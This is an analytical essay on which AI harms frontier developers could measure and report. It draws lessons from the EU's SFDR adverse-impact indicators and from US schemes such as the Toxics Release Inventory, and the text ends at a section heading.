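# Mandatory impact reporting for frontier AI developers: which harms can be measured and reported

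## What an impact indicator is, and which ones have been proposed for AI developers

In impact reporting, a company regularly publishes figures, in fixed units, on how its activities affect people and the environment. For AI, it would require the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to report every quarter or year how much harm of particular kinds their systems have done. Nobody has yet settled which figures they should report. Academic researchers and the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI have published lists of candidates, and the lists differ a good deal in what they count and who would supply the data.

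Lawmakers call these companies frontier developers. Statutes identify them by the computing power used in training, by revenue, or by both. An executive order by President Biden, since revoked, set its initial threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for training a model, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a frontier model as a highly capable one that could pose severe risks to public safety. Neither approach takes account of how many people use the model. This makes them an awkward fit for harm reporting, because a modest model in a popular app can do more harm than a state-of-the-art one with few users.

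A periodic impact indicator is a defined quantity, with a unit and a calculation rule, that a company files at fixed intervals whether or not anything has gone wrong. Few governments have tried requiring one. The other three things a law can require of a frontier developer are capability results, which are scores on tests of what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software; descriptions of safeguards, which cover the filters, monitoring and staff procedures meant to prevent misuse; and event reports, due within a set time after a defined incident.

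Event reports come closest to indicators, since they too concern harm that has happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how they usually work in other fields. The regulator specifies what realised harm makes an event reportable. Businesses must then report such events, and members of the public may. This gives the regulator a set of individual cases, from which it can't work out how often a product causes harm. Ten reports in a year could describe a safe product with a hundred million users or a dangerous one with ten thousand, and a year without reports could mean either that no reportable harm occurred or that nobody looked for it.

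An indicator also differs from a risk assessment. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 progress report by Pratt and Tanjaya for Partnership on AI, defines risks as potential negative effects on society and harms as actual ones. Usage varies even within that organisation. Its *AI Disclosure Recommendations*, a July 2026 draft, defines "impacts" to include both actual and potential effects, good and bad. A regulator that adopted this definition would get forecasts mixed with counts of actual effects. The narrower term, adverse impact, covers only harm already done to people, institutions or the environment.

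### Five questions for any indicator

Whether a government could sensibly require a given indicator comes down to five questions.

1. What exactly counts as the harm?
2. What is the unit, and what is the denominator, meaning the amount of use or exposure by which one divides a count of harms to get a rate?
3. How much of the harm can one attribute to this developer's system?
4. Who holds the data?
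5. Can an outsider check the figure?

A legislature might, for example, want developers to report fraud that criminals commit with a chatbot. It would first have to define which cases count, because a criminal might ask for a script and never send it, send it and fool nobody, or use it to steal someone's savings. The drafters might choose to count only completed fraud, defined as cases in which a person lost money after receiving at least one message that the chatbot wrote.

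The unit could then be victims or dollars, and either is defensible. The denominator also matters, because the number of victims can rise while the rate falls. Suppose 12,000 people lose money in the spring, when the chatbot has 60 million users, and 18,000 in the summer, when it has 120 million. The number of victims has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 200 per million users to 150.

It is harder to attribute the harm to the developer's chatbot, because the swindlers would have defrauded some of those 18,000 people anyway, with handwritten scripts or a rival's chatbot. The developer's share is the difference between the number of people defrauded that summer and the number who would have been defrauded without its product, and nobody can observe the second number. The drafters could count every case in which the chatbot was used, which is simple but overstates the effect, or they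 could give up on attribution and say so in the rule.

The evidence is also split among several parties. The developer's logs contain the script but not the bank transfer. The bank sees the transfer but doesn't know that a chatbot was involved, and the victim has the message but usually cannot tell what wrote it. If the swindler reached the model through another firm's app, that firm holds the account details. If he downloaded a model and ran it on his own computer, there may be no company with a record of its use.

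Because nobody can measure the impact of this fraud directly, the developer reports a proxy, a measurable figure that stands in for it. Here the proxy is the number of accounts closed for fraud per million active accounts. An auditor could check a sample of the closed accounts to confirm that the closures were justified. Finding the fraudsters whom the company missed would be harder, and a company that searched less hard would report a better number. The figure therefore reflects enforcement at least as much as fraud. A legislature might still want it, provided that nobody reads it as the amount of fraud.

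### How a reliable number can measure the wrong thing

Lack of data was only part of the problem in the fraud example. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) point out that a metric can produce perfectly reliable numbers without capturing what anyone cares about, and they propose a procedure for choosing metrics to guard against this.

Under this procedure, the designer of a metric starts with a concept, a broad value such as fairness or safety, and chooses the conception, or specific interpretation, that best serves the concept's purpose in that setting. The designer then breaks the conception into measurable attributes and gives each a weight, with a reason for it. These weighted attributes make up the metric. One concept often needs several metrics. For example, a lottery for jobs gives everyone an equal chance, but most people still consider it unfair because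 they also expect hiring to take account of merit.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's main example is a bank that uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan. The bank can compare the rates at which two groups receive loans, which statisticians call demographic parity. It can also compare the system's errors across the groups, particularly false positives, which here are loans that the borrower turns out to be unable to repay. Optimising every such measure at once is mathematically impossible in virtually all cases, so somebody must choose among them. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite simulations by Liu and colleagues from 2018 in which equalising approval rates sometimes hurt the disadvantaged group. The bank gave many loans to people who could not afford them, and in a substantial number of runs the harm from defaults outweighed the benefit of wider access to credit. When the simulated bank equalised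 false positive rates instead, the gap in defaults between the groups did not appear. A bank that published accurate approval rates could therefore have been praised for the more harmful system.

In the loan case, they justify measuring false positives with the philosopher John Rawls's argument that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. On that view, the metric should track whichever error harms the worst-off group most, which would be unpayable loans in banking and perhaps missed diagnoses in medicine. A different conception of fairness can lead to a different metric. In insurance, if fairness means that everybody shares all risks equally, everyone should pay the same premium. If it means that people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, premiums should follow expected damages, and charging men and women the same on average is a mistake where their risks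 differ.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that such disputes will remain difficult in practice, so they recommend that assessors disclose which conception they adopted and why. This is sensible advice for a voluntary report but not quite enough for a mandatory one. If each company chooses its own conception, nobody will be able to compare the figures, and each company will have a motive to choose the conception that flatters it. Companies that greenwash do much the same when they disclose the environmental figures on which they do well and leave out the rest. The legislature would have to choose the conception itself and publish its reasons.

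A reporting rule cannot simply adopt an existing metric. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) extracted 791 measures of whether AI systems live up to ethical principles from 257 academic articles. The paper distinguishes a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm, from harm that people experience. It found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or its training data, to a harm that users then experienced. One of the measures, the HONEST score, is the proportion of a model's text completions that contain offensive language, and it does not measure whether reading them hurt anyone. Only 213 of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. For harms to society at large, the paper found measures of environmental damage and of people's poor understanding of AI systems, but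 none of cultural, political or socio-economic harm.

Their database search covered computing literature up to August 2023, so it misses most of the work on chatbots in mass use. It also leaves out research by economists and epidemiologists, who are most likely to study harm directly. I would not conclude from it that AI harms cannot be measured.

The review does support caution about treating a metric from that literature as an impact indicator. Fairness, privacy and explainability are the most-studied values, but the standardised data needed to track them over time still do not exist, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

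### The supply chain and the first list

A model usually reaches the people it affects through several companies. The developer trains the model. The host runs it on servers and sells access. The application provider builds the product that people open, and the deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses that product on its own patients or staff. One firm can fill several of these roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI, which is developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT. It also gives an example of two firms splitting the roles: Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, a model developed by the French company Mistral. The language-learning company Duolingo builds an application on OpenAI's GPT-4.

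What each party can report depends on this arrangement. Application providers receive their users' data, and hosts process it too, but customers expect hosts to respect their privacy. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with the hardware can host it, and collecting usage data at scale becomes difficult.

Stein and colleagues propose nine data points that governments could start requesting, and give a use, a drawback and a precedent for each. Hosts could report the total volume of use, which would help governments see how fast AI is spreading, but the figure is coarse and a survey might do as well. Hosts could also break the volume down by industry code to show which sectors depend too heavily on one supplier. This breakdown might reveal gaps in the market to competitors, though the US Census Bureau already collects similar information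 by survey. Hosts could also report minutes of downtime, as payment firms do to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Governments could ask application providers for the purposes for which people use a product (such as therapy or screening CVs), the degree to which the product operates other software, and anonymised chat logs from users who consent. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that users who know they are sharing their chats are not a representative sample.

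Most of the nine indicators describe how AI is used. Only two are directly about harm, namely incident reports and misuse statistics such as declined requests and closed accounts. The difficulty with incident reports is deciding what counts as an AI incident. Stein and colleagues note that misuse statistics give developers an incentive to detect less, as in the fraud example.

They emphasise use because, they argue, researchers could combine usage data with employment statistics and surveys of affected people to infer causes, for instance by comparing economic outcomes across regions with the amount of AI use in each. This is a sound research programme, but it does not give companies a calculation they could repeat every quarter. The usage figures are more immediately useful as denominators.

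### Partnership on AI's indicators, and material to whom

Pratt and Tanjaya propose three groups of "societal impact indicators" that come closer to measuring harm. The labour group covers risks and opportunities in data sourcing, tasks and the workforce. The environmental group covers computing power, energy, water, emissions and data centre locations. The synthetic-content group covers methods for disclosing that AI made an image or text, and how often people interact with disclosure labels. Pratt and Tanjaya warn that it may not be possible to attribute impacts directly to specific models, and they treat aggregate usage data as a prerequisite.

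The groups of indicators are at very different stages of development. Energy and water use already have standard units. The labour entries are only topics, and someone would still have to write an indicator for each. Counting interactions with labels measures labelling, and it misses forged videos without a label, which are the most likely to deceive. Elsewhere, Pratt and Tanjaya briefly mention the percentage of prompts that result in non-consensual intimate imagery. This measure is closer to a finished indicator than most of the formal list because it has a defined event and a denominator.

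The July 2026 draft from Partnership on AI is broader and less specific. Its impact metrics include system performance, safety and incident reports, audit results, the quantity and quality of jobs, human rights such as privacy and equality, and environmental and community effects, but it gives no units or formulas. The draft says that many AI impacts are "not suited to numeric measurement". It is presented as guidance for applying existing reporting standards, not as a new obligation.

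Those standards are based on materiality, the test of whether information matters enough to disclose. Under financial materiality, a company discloses what could influence the decisions of investors, lenders and other creditors. Under impact materiality, it discloses serious effects on people, society or the environment, whether or not they affect the company's finances. The standards of the International Sustainability Standards Board use the financial test, those of the Global Reporting Initiative use the impact test, and the European Sustainability Reporting Standards use both. None of these standards has a topic dedicated to AI.

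The choice of materiality test can decide whether a harm is reported at all. If swindlers use a chatbot to take 50 million dollars from strangers, and the developer faces no lawsuit and loses no customers, the loss may never count as financially material. According to the recommendations, the two tests are interconnected because a company's earnings depend over time on its relations with society. That may be true, but a harm can go on for years before it affects the company's accounts. Both tests also let the company judge what is material, which a fixed list of mandatory indicators would not.

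### Different information for different readers

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, focus on severe risks and organize their framework by who should receive each kind of information. Developers would give details of training, current applications and usage statistics only to government. They would share safety evaluations, concrete harms, near misses and descriptions of safeguards with government, independent experts who can keep the information secure, and other developers that contribute their own reports. These restrictions protect trade secrets and keep dangerous details, such as a method for making malware, from people who would use them.

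The proposal suits warnings better than indicators, because it mostly covers capability results, safeguards and incidents, and does not specify how often anyone would report. Outside experts would receive information on harms but not usage statistics, so they could not calculate a rate of harm. The general public would receive neither.

The table below lists the main candidate indicators. Stein and colleagues identify who usually holds the usage figures. For the other rows, the holder is inferred from who runs the meter, the account system or the payroll. The units are illustrative.

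| Candidate indicator | Possible unit | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Total use | Requests or active users per month | Host |
| Use by sector or region | Requests per industry code or region | Host |
| Use by purpose | Share of requests for each purpose | Application provider |
| Outages | Minutes unavailable per month | Host |
| Declined requests and closed accounts | Number per million requests or accounts | Host and application provider |
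| Serious incidents | Incidents per year, by severity | Deployer and application provider first; developer once they pass the news on |
| Energy, water and emissions | Kilowatt-hours, litres, tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Host or its data-centre operator; developer for training |
| Jobs lost or created | Posts per year | Deployer, as employer |
| Interactions with synthetic-content labels | Labels viewed or opened | Application provider, including social platforms |
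| Effects on privacy and equality | None agreed | Deployer, in part |

Developing a model gives a company rather little of this information. Frontier developers can report usage and misuse mainly because many of them also host their models and run their own applications. A reporting duty that falls only on developers will produce good data on services like ChatGPT, but limited data on everything that other firms build with the same models.

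### Compulsion and its main difficulty

Stein and colleagues see a place for voluntary reporting, which is lighter and more flexible than a legal duty. But they say it depends on goodwill, which may bias the picture towards the companies that choose to share most. Legislation secures broad compliance, and they cite a working model in Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, under which the Office for National Statistics can require businesses to answer its surveys. Kolt and colleagues add that a developer will hesitate to expose its failures without an assurance that its rivals will do the same. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that reporting adverse events also narrows the gap between what industry and government know. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reports that voluntary publication has so far left the prevalence of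 harms unknown.

The main objection to mandatory reporting is that a legal obligation to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Kolt and colleagues raise this concern even though they broadly favour reporting. Disclosing a problem brings bad publicity and possibly a lawsuit, and a company that never looks for problems has none to disclose. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) raises a second objection, the cost to smaller developers and organisations in the Global South, but this is a weaker argument against a rule that covers only the largest companies.

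Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would shield a company from liability arising from what it reports, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting and auditors approved by the regulator. These would help, but a safe harbour does not prevent bad publicity, and a penalty for false figures does not apply to a company that barely searches and truthfully reports what it finds. The objection therefore still largely holds wherever the figure depends on how hard the company looks, as it does with fraud and other misuse. It hardly applies to electricity, because the supplier meters the data centre's use for billing regardless of whether the developer wants to know the total.

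## The European Union's list of adverse-impact indicators for investors

European regulators have for some years required companies to publish harm figures in fixed units. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2088 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), requires large investors to report each year on the damage that the companies in their portfolios do to people and the environment, which lawyers call "principal adverse impacts". The rules supply most of what the AI proposals lack: a list of harms, a unit and calculation rule for each, and an annual deadline.

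Investors are also in much the same position as an AI developer whose models reach the public through other firms. A fund manager doesn't run the factories it reports on, so it relies on figures from the companies that do, or on estimates from data vendors, and many of the published figures are poor as a result. In November 2026, the EU's legislators agreed on a reform that will very probably abolish the report on an investor's whole portfolio and keep a shorter one for certain funds.

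### Who must report, and who may decline

The duty covers asset managers, insurers, pension funds, banks and investment firms. *Principal Adverse Impact disclosures under the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation* (2025), by the European Supervisory Authorities (the EU's three financial supervisors), describes how it works. A firm must publish a statement on its website if it averaged more than 500 employees over the financial year, or is the parent of a large group with more than 500 in total. Each statement covers a calendar year and is due by the following 30 June.

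Smaller firms can "comply or explain", which means they either publish the figures, under the same detailed rules as large firms, or say why they don't consider adverse impacts. The European Commission (2022) expected clear reasons from a firm that ignored, for example, environmental damage or social injustice caused by its investments.

Firms that explained why they had not reported the indicators mostly gave excuses. National regulators told the European Supervisory Authorities that these firms cited limited resources or missing data, repeated the same stock wording every year, and did not say when they would start reporting. Some small managers wrongly believed they could leave out the figures because they sold no green funds. If a legislature let AI developers explain instead of report, it would have to set a time limit, or developers could cite missing data indefinitely.

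The 500-employee threshold makes reporting compulsory for few firms. In the national regulators' returns for 2025, which are incomplete, fewer than 200 firms had to report, well over 1,200 published figures voluntarily, and about as many declined. Firms with few employees can manage a great deal of money. In the countries that supplied figures, asset managers for which reporting was optional handled about €5.9 trillion. The supervisors have said in three successive annual reports that headcount may be a poor measure of adverse impact, and they suggest a threshold based on the total value of a firm's investments. Training-compute thresholds for AI developers have a similar weakness because they don't account for how many people use a model.

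### The template and its indicators

The European Commission (2022) prescribed a single template so that readers could compare investors. Its main part is a table with a row for each indicator, where the investor enters the year's figure, an explanation, and the actions it has taken or plans to take. Of the eighteen mandatory indicators, fourteen apply to investments in companies, two to government debt and two to property. An investor must also choose at least two more from optional lists, which include the rate of accidents at work and convictions for corruption.

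Several of the 14 company indicators measure amounts of pollution, such as tonnes of greenhouse gas or hazardous waste. Others measure the percentage of the portfolio invested in certain companies, such as fossil fuel companies or those whose activities harm areas of sensitive biodiversity. These percentages measure how much money is in harmful companies but not how much harm the companies do, so ten million euros invested in a company that damaged one pond counts the same as ten million in a company that ruined an estuary.

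One of the 14 indicators is the share of investments in companies that lack procedures for monitoring their compliance with two international codes of conduct, the UN Global Compact and the OECD guidelines for multinationals. This indicator doesn't measure harm. The European Supervisory Authorities proposed making it optional in their *Final Report on draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2023), because it had revealed little about actual impacts in the first statements.

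The same draft shows how existing data influence which harms reach a mandatory list. The supervisors wanted more social indicators and added the share of employees earning less than an adequate wage, investment in tobacco growers and manufacturers, and profits that large companies accumulate in tax havens. They took the definition of an adequate wage from the standards companies already report under. They moved interference with trade unions to the optional list because those standards mention it only as an example of something a company might disclose.

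They also proposed to simplify the corruption indicator. Investors had been reporting the number of convictions and the amount of fines. Under the draft, they would report the share of their investments in companies with any conviction or fine, so a company with one small fine would be counted the same way as a company with twenty large ones. As of September 2025, the Commission had not adopted the draft.

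### Dividing a company's emissions among its investors

A company may have thousands of shareholders and lenders, so the rules need a way to divide its emissions among them. They assign each investor a share of the emissions equal to its share of the company's value:

**Financed emissions** = the sum, over all companies held, of (value of the holding ÷ enterprise value of the company) × the company's emissions

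**Carbon footprint** = financed emissions ÷ value of all investments in millions of euros

The *Template principal adverse sustainability impacts statement* defines enterprise value as the market value of a company's shares plus the book value of its debt and of minority stakes in its subsidiaries, without deducting cash. Emissions are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and include the company's own (scope 1), those from the energy it buys (scope 2) and those elsewhere in its value chain (scope 3). Including scope 3 leads to double counting across a portfolio, because an oil company's scope 3 emissions include the exhaust emissions that a haulage company reports under scope 1.

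Suppose an investor holds €10 million of firm A, which has an enterprise value of €100 million and emits 50,000 tonnes a year. The investor also holds €30 million of firm B, which has an enterprise value of €600 million and emits 200,000 tonnes a year.

- Firm A: 10 ÷ 100 × 50,000 = 5,000 tonnes
- Firm B: 30 ÷ 600 × 200,000 = 10,000 tonnes
- Financed emissions: 15,000 tonnes
- Carbon footprint: 15,000 ÷ 40 = 375 tonnes per million euros invested

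This is close to the figures real investors publish. In the 65 asset managers' statements that the European Supervisory Authorities examined, the footprint averaged 419 tonnes per million euros and ranged from 3 to 878.

The formula attributes emissions to investors by convention. If the investor sold its stake in firm A, somebody else would buy it and firm A would probably emit as much as before, so the 5,000 tonnes do not estimate the emissions that the investor causes. The convention is still useful because two investors with the same holdings and data get the same result. An AI rule could similarly divide each case of fraud equally among the AI products that the swindler used, as long as nobody treated the result as the number of frauds that each product caused.

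The denominator can distort the footprint too. If share and bond prices rose until both holdings and both enterprise values had doubled, financed emissions would stay at 15,000 tonnes, but the portfolio would be worth €80 million and the footprint would fall to 187.5, even though neither firm had cut its emissions. The supervisors commend firms that split each year's change into real reductions, market movements, purchases and sales, and changes of method, but many firms offered no explanation.

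### Vendors, estimates and zeros

Unlike the two firms in the example, many companies don't measure and publish their emissions. When a figure is missing, the investor must describe its best efforts to get it by asking the company, doing its own research, working with data providers or outside experts, or making reasonable assumptions. Investors with thousands of holdings usually buy the data from commercial vendors, which collect published figures and estimate many of the missing ones, often from a company's industry and size.

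Suppose firm B does not publish its emissions, and one vendor estimates them at 100,000 tonnes and another at 300,000. With the first estimate, the investor's financed emissions are 10,000 tonnes and its footprint is 250. With the second, its financed emissions are 20,000 tonnes and its footprint is 500. Without selling any shares, the investor could halve its reported footprint by switching from the second vendor to the first.

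Many investors use cruder methods when they lack data. For 11 of the 18 indicators, including total greenhouse gas emissions and carbon footprint, the European Supervisory Authorities found that investors had generally entered zero for companies they lacked data on. In the example, this would count only firm A's 5,000 tonnes and give a footprint of 125, a third of the true figure. For several other indicators, such as the gender pay gap, investors typically applied the average of the companies they had data on. If the investor in the example did this for its footprint, it would assume that firm B emits as much per euro invested as firm A and report 500.

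Entering zero is the worst of these methods because the investor with the least data reports the least harm, which rewards ignorance. AI developers' misuse figures have the same problem, since a developer with less data on misuse reports less of it.

Differences in method also make the figures hard to compare. Firms calculated two energy indicators, the non-renewable share of energy and energy use per unit of revenue, in such different ways that the supervisors left both out of their comparison of company statements. Some figures changed from one year to the next because a vendor had revised its method. Others changed because firms restated their 2022 figures a year later, and only a few of those firms acknowledged it.

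Besides data, many of the vendors sell ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Regulation (EU) 2024/3005 covers firms that issue such ratings, but it does not impose a common rating method. It also excludes data that contain no rating or score, so it would not cover a vendor's estimate of firm B's tonnage. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go a little further by requiring fund managers that quote ESG ratings in their marketing to publish information about those ratings on their websites. It would also let investors ask for the data sources and assumptions behind any estimate.

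### Which harms have data

The best evidence on coverage comes from individual funds, which can choose to report the same indicators. The table below uses figures for January 2025 that the European Supervisory Authorities obtained from Morningstar, an investment data company. It shows coverage, the share of a fund's relevant investments for which it has data, among funds that promote environmental or social characteristics. Between about 4,900 and 7,600 of these funds reported each company indicator. Because these funds market themselves partly on their green or social credentials, coverage may well be worse in ordinary funds.

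| Indicator | Unit | Average coverage | Median coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | | | |
| Total greenhouse gas emissions | Tonnes | 77% | 87% |
| Carbon footprint | Tonnes per €m invested | 77% | 88% |
| Greenhouse gas intensity | Tonnes per €m of revenue | 80% | 90% |
| Fossil fuel companies | % of investments | 78% | 91% |
| Non-renewable energy: consumption | % of energy | 65% | 70% |
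| Non-renewable energy: production | % of energy | 39% | 27% |
| Energy use in high-impact sectors | GWh per €m of revenue | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Harm to biodiversity-sensitive areas | % of investments | 75% | 88% |
| Emissions to water | Tonnes per €m invested | 13% | 3% |
| Hazardous and radioactive waste | Tonnes per €m invested | 57% | 56% |
| Violations of UN and OECD codes | % of investments | 81% | 92% |
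| No procedures to monitor compliance with those codes | % of investments | 77% | 88% |
| Gender pay gap | % | 34% | 29% |
| Gender diversity of boards | % | 77% | 88% |
| Controversial weapons | % of investments | 82% | 93% |
| **Governments** | | | |
| Greenhouse gas intensity | Tonnes per €m of GDP | 37% | 21% |
| Countries subject to social violations | Number | 45% | 32% |
| **Property** | | | |
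| Fossil fuels | % of property investments | 80% | 95% |
| Energy-inefficient buildings | % of property investments | 92% | 94% |

Water pollution had by far the worst data. Half the funds had figures for 3% of their investments or less, and 1,615 funds had none. Data on the gender pay gap were also thin, even though every employer can calculate it from payroll records. The high coverage for property is based on few funds, since only 65 reported the first of the two indicators and 27 the second.

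Coverage can improve quickly. Between July 2024 and January 2025, it rose by nine percentage points for hazardous waste and by eight for the gender pay gap. This is some reason to make an indicator mandatory before its data are good, as long as readers can see how poor the data still are.

High coverage of violations and weapons needs more careful interpretation, because a vendor can search news and public records for misconduct and enter zero if it finds none. A fund may therefore have "data" on a company about which little is known. Many firms reported zero for various indicators and added that this was to the best of their knowledge, so supervisors found it hard to judge how relevant the figure was. A count of AI incidents would be open to the same doubt. Outside records could help to check it, but they also have gaps.

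When coverage is poor, a few extreme values can change an average sharply. The average for hazardous waste in the asset managers' statements fell in one year from about 370 tonnes per million euros to 76. Industry is very unlikely to have cut its waste anywhere near that fast. The highest single figure fell from about 15,400 tonnes to 3,300, which alone is enough to explain roughly two-thirds of the fall in the average.

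Some published statements contained basic errors. Among insurers and pension companies, the highest reported share of investments in companies that harm sensitive areas was 110%. One firm gave its figures in US dollars, and a few counted only carbon dioxide, although the rules require all greenhouse gases. Regulators could catch such errors with simple automatic checks, but most national regulators have no software for this. Investors also don't have to send regulators their statements, so officials have to find each one on a website and copy the numbers by hand.

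### Separating measured figures from estimates

The European Supervisory Authorities also asked national regulators to score the statements out of five. Punctuality got the highest average, 4.3. The lowest, 3.2, was for how well firms quantified the actions they had taken on their impacts, and promises to "continue to monitor" were common. But the supervisors saw steady improvement overall and credit the template with making firms somewhat easier to compare.

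Their most useful advice to the Commission was that investors could state separately what proportion of their investments they have data for and what proportion they estimate. In the example, emissions are measured for the €10 million invested in firm A and estimated for the €30 million invested in firm B, so the investor would report 25% measured and 75% estimated. Readers would then know how little they can rely on a footprint of 250 or 500.

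The supervisors' 2023 draft had proposed basing the calculation on the share of the impact instead of the share of the investments. With that method, firm A accounts for half of the financed emissions if the first vendor is right about firm B, but only a quarter if the second vendor is, so the measured share depends on the estimate. The share of investments is the better choice for a rule because it avoids this problem. A frontier developer could report electricity use in the same way, with one figure for the data centres where it has meter readings and another for those where it relies on a supplier's estimate.

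### Whether the statements are worth their cost

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the company-level statements. It estimated this would save €56 million a year, about a quarter of what firms spend on all SFDR disclosures. Small and medium-sized firms, which make up most of the industry, bear about €43 million a year of the company-level costs. They pay more relative to their size because even a minimal statement takes a certain amount of work.

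The Commission also argued that the statements duplicate other reports. Large companies, including large financial firms, already publish information on their impacts under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. Some organisations that answered the Commission's 2023 consultation doubted whether the SFDR was the right place for company-level reports.

It complained more broadly that the SFDR had not served investors well. Savers found the information hard to understand and compare, and fund managers struggled to obtain reliable data. National regulators also told the supervisors that the statements were often too long and technical for an average consumer.

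The cost argument is weaker than it first appears. The €56 million comes to less than €10 a year per million euros of assets, even when spread over only the €5.9 trillion held by asset managers that were free not to report. Small and medium-sized firms, which the EU normally defines as those with fewer than 250 employees, already have the right to explain why they don't report instead of reporting, unless they head a large group. They therefore chose to bear part of their cost, though some may have felt pressure from clients to do so.

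The argument about duplication also has a gap. In a separate package known as the Omnibus, the Commission has proposed limiting the reporting directive to the largest companies. An investor outside the directive would then publish no company-level impact figures under either law. Fewer companies would also publish the raw figures that every investor's calculation depends on, so vendors would have to estimate more of them. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, at first gave a negative opinion on the assessment of the new system. Among other things, it asked for better evidence that the system could work when the Omnibus was reducing the supply of data.

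The main argument for keeping the statements is that they are improving and could be much cheaper. The supervisors suggested a shorter version with fewer indicators, in a machine-readable format and in a central EU database. This would make the documents shorter and spare officials from searching manually, but it would not produce data that companies have never collected.

Neither supporters nor critics have shown whether the statements reduce harm. Some national regulators noted that firms in their markets had not yet thoroughly connected their figures to their efforts to influence the companies they own. After only a few years of reporting, this is not strong evidence against the scheme, but supporters have little evidence of benefits to justify even a modest cost. The balance of benefits and costs should be better for indicators that a frontier developer can calculate from its own logs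 and meters. If it had to collect data from thousands of business customers, it would face the same problem as the investors.

### What the reform keeps

According to Mondaq's *SFDR 2.0 In Focus*, both the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament wanted to end the duty to produce company-level statements as soon as the new law enters into force. The Commission would have kept the duty through the transition period. The Council adopted its position in June 2026. The Parliament's economic affairs committee followed on 10 September with a draft that, Mondaq's *SFDR 2.0* reports, it presented as a way to simplify the rules and cut costs while keeping sustainable investments credible. The full Parliament announced its position on 5 October.

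The Council was stricter than the Commission on individual funds. The Commission planned three labels. "Sustainable" funds contribute to environmental or social goals, "transition" funds invest in companies on a credible path towards those goals, and "ESG basics" funds take some account of them. The Commission would have required sustainable and transition funds to disclose their main adverse impacts but let them choose their own indicators or describe the impacts in words, which would have made funds very difficult to compare. The Council insisted on at least three mandatory indicators for both kinds of fund, as Mondaq's *Council Position On SFDR Reform Agreed* explains.

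The negotiators reached a political agreement on 19 November 2026. William Fry's *SFDR 2.0* (2026) says that, under the deal, the mandatory indicators for both transition and sustainable funds will include greenhouse gas emissions. They will also include exposure to fossil fuel companies for transition funds, and activities that harm biodiversity-sensitive areas for sustainable funds. ESG basics funds will have to disclose only their exposure to fossil fuels. The Commission will set the full list later in more detailed rules.

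Loyens & Loeff's *SFDR 2.0* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December, the Council and the Parliament had not yet formally confirmed the deal and the final text was not public. The new rules will apply two years after publication, which William Fry expects to mean December 2028. If the final text ends the company-level duty as soon as it enters into force, as both institutions wanted, the statements investors published in June 2026 may be the last compulsory ones.

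The three indicators certain to be on the new list all had average coverage of 75% or more. The indicators for water pollution, with average coverage of 13%, and the gender pay gap, with 34%, may be left off.

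## Reporting of toxic releases, vehicle crashes and drug side effects

Under three American schemes, the company that runs the factory, makes the car or sells the medicine reports directly to a regulator, whereas the European investors had to collect figures from companies they did not run. Each scheme's figures still have a different weakness. Factories may estimate their pollution instead of measuring it, companies with automated cars report crashes but not miles driven, and drug companies never hear about most side effects.

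### How factories estimate their toxic releases

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A plant has to report if it belongs to a listed industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and handles more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical in a year. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds manufactured or processed, or 10,000 pounds used in another way, such as for cleaning. For lead and many other substances that persist in the environment, it is 100 pounds or less.

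The plant files a form for each chemical, listing how many pounds it released into air, water and land, and how many it recycled, treated or sent elsewhere. Forms for a calendar year are due by the following 1 July. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the results plant by plant, so residents can look up nearby factories. The original law set fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, and the limit has since risen with inflation.

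The law has no expiry date, and the list of chemicals is still growing. In February 2026, EPA added PFHxS-Na, one of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS (EPA, 2026). According to EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* (2026), this brings the number of PFAS on the list to 206, and plants must file their first reports on the new one by July 2027. The list had 196 PFAS after an addition in May 2024, according to EPA's *TRI Laws and Regulatory Activities*. Each addition can raise the national total of reported releases even if no plant pollutes more, so measuring a trend requires comparing the same chemicals each year.

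Plants can report to the inventory without installing any monitors. A plant uses the measurements it already takes, for instance because a permit requires them. If it has none, it makes a reasonable estimate and enters a code for the method. It might multiply its output by an emission factor, a published average such as the pounds of solvent that evaporate per ton of paint. An emission factor assumes a typical plant, so the estimate does not reflect a leaking valve or unusually good maintenance.

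A plant may also estimate its releases by mass balance, subtracting the amount of a chemical it can account for from the amount it bought. Suppose a factory buys 100,000 pounds of solvent in a year. It calculates that 70,000 pounds left in its products and 20,000 in waste drums, so it reports that the remaining 10,000 evaporated. If the products actually contained 73,500 pounds, 5% more than the factory calculated, only 6,500 pounds evaporated and the reported figure is more than 50% too high. An equal error in the other direction would make the reported figure 3,500 pounds too low.

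### Whether factories cut pollution or changed the estimate

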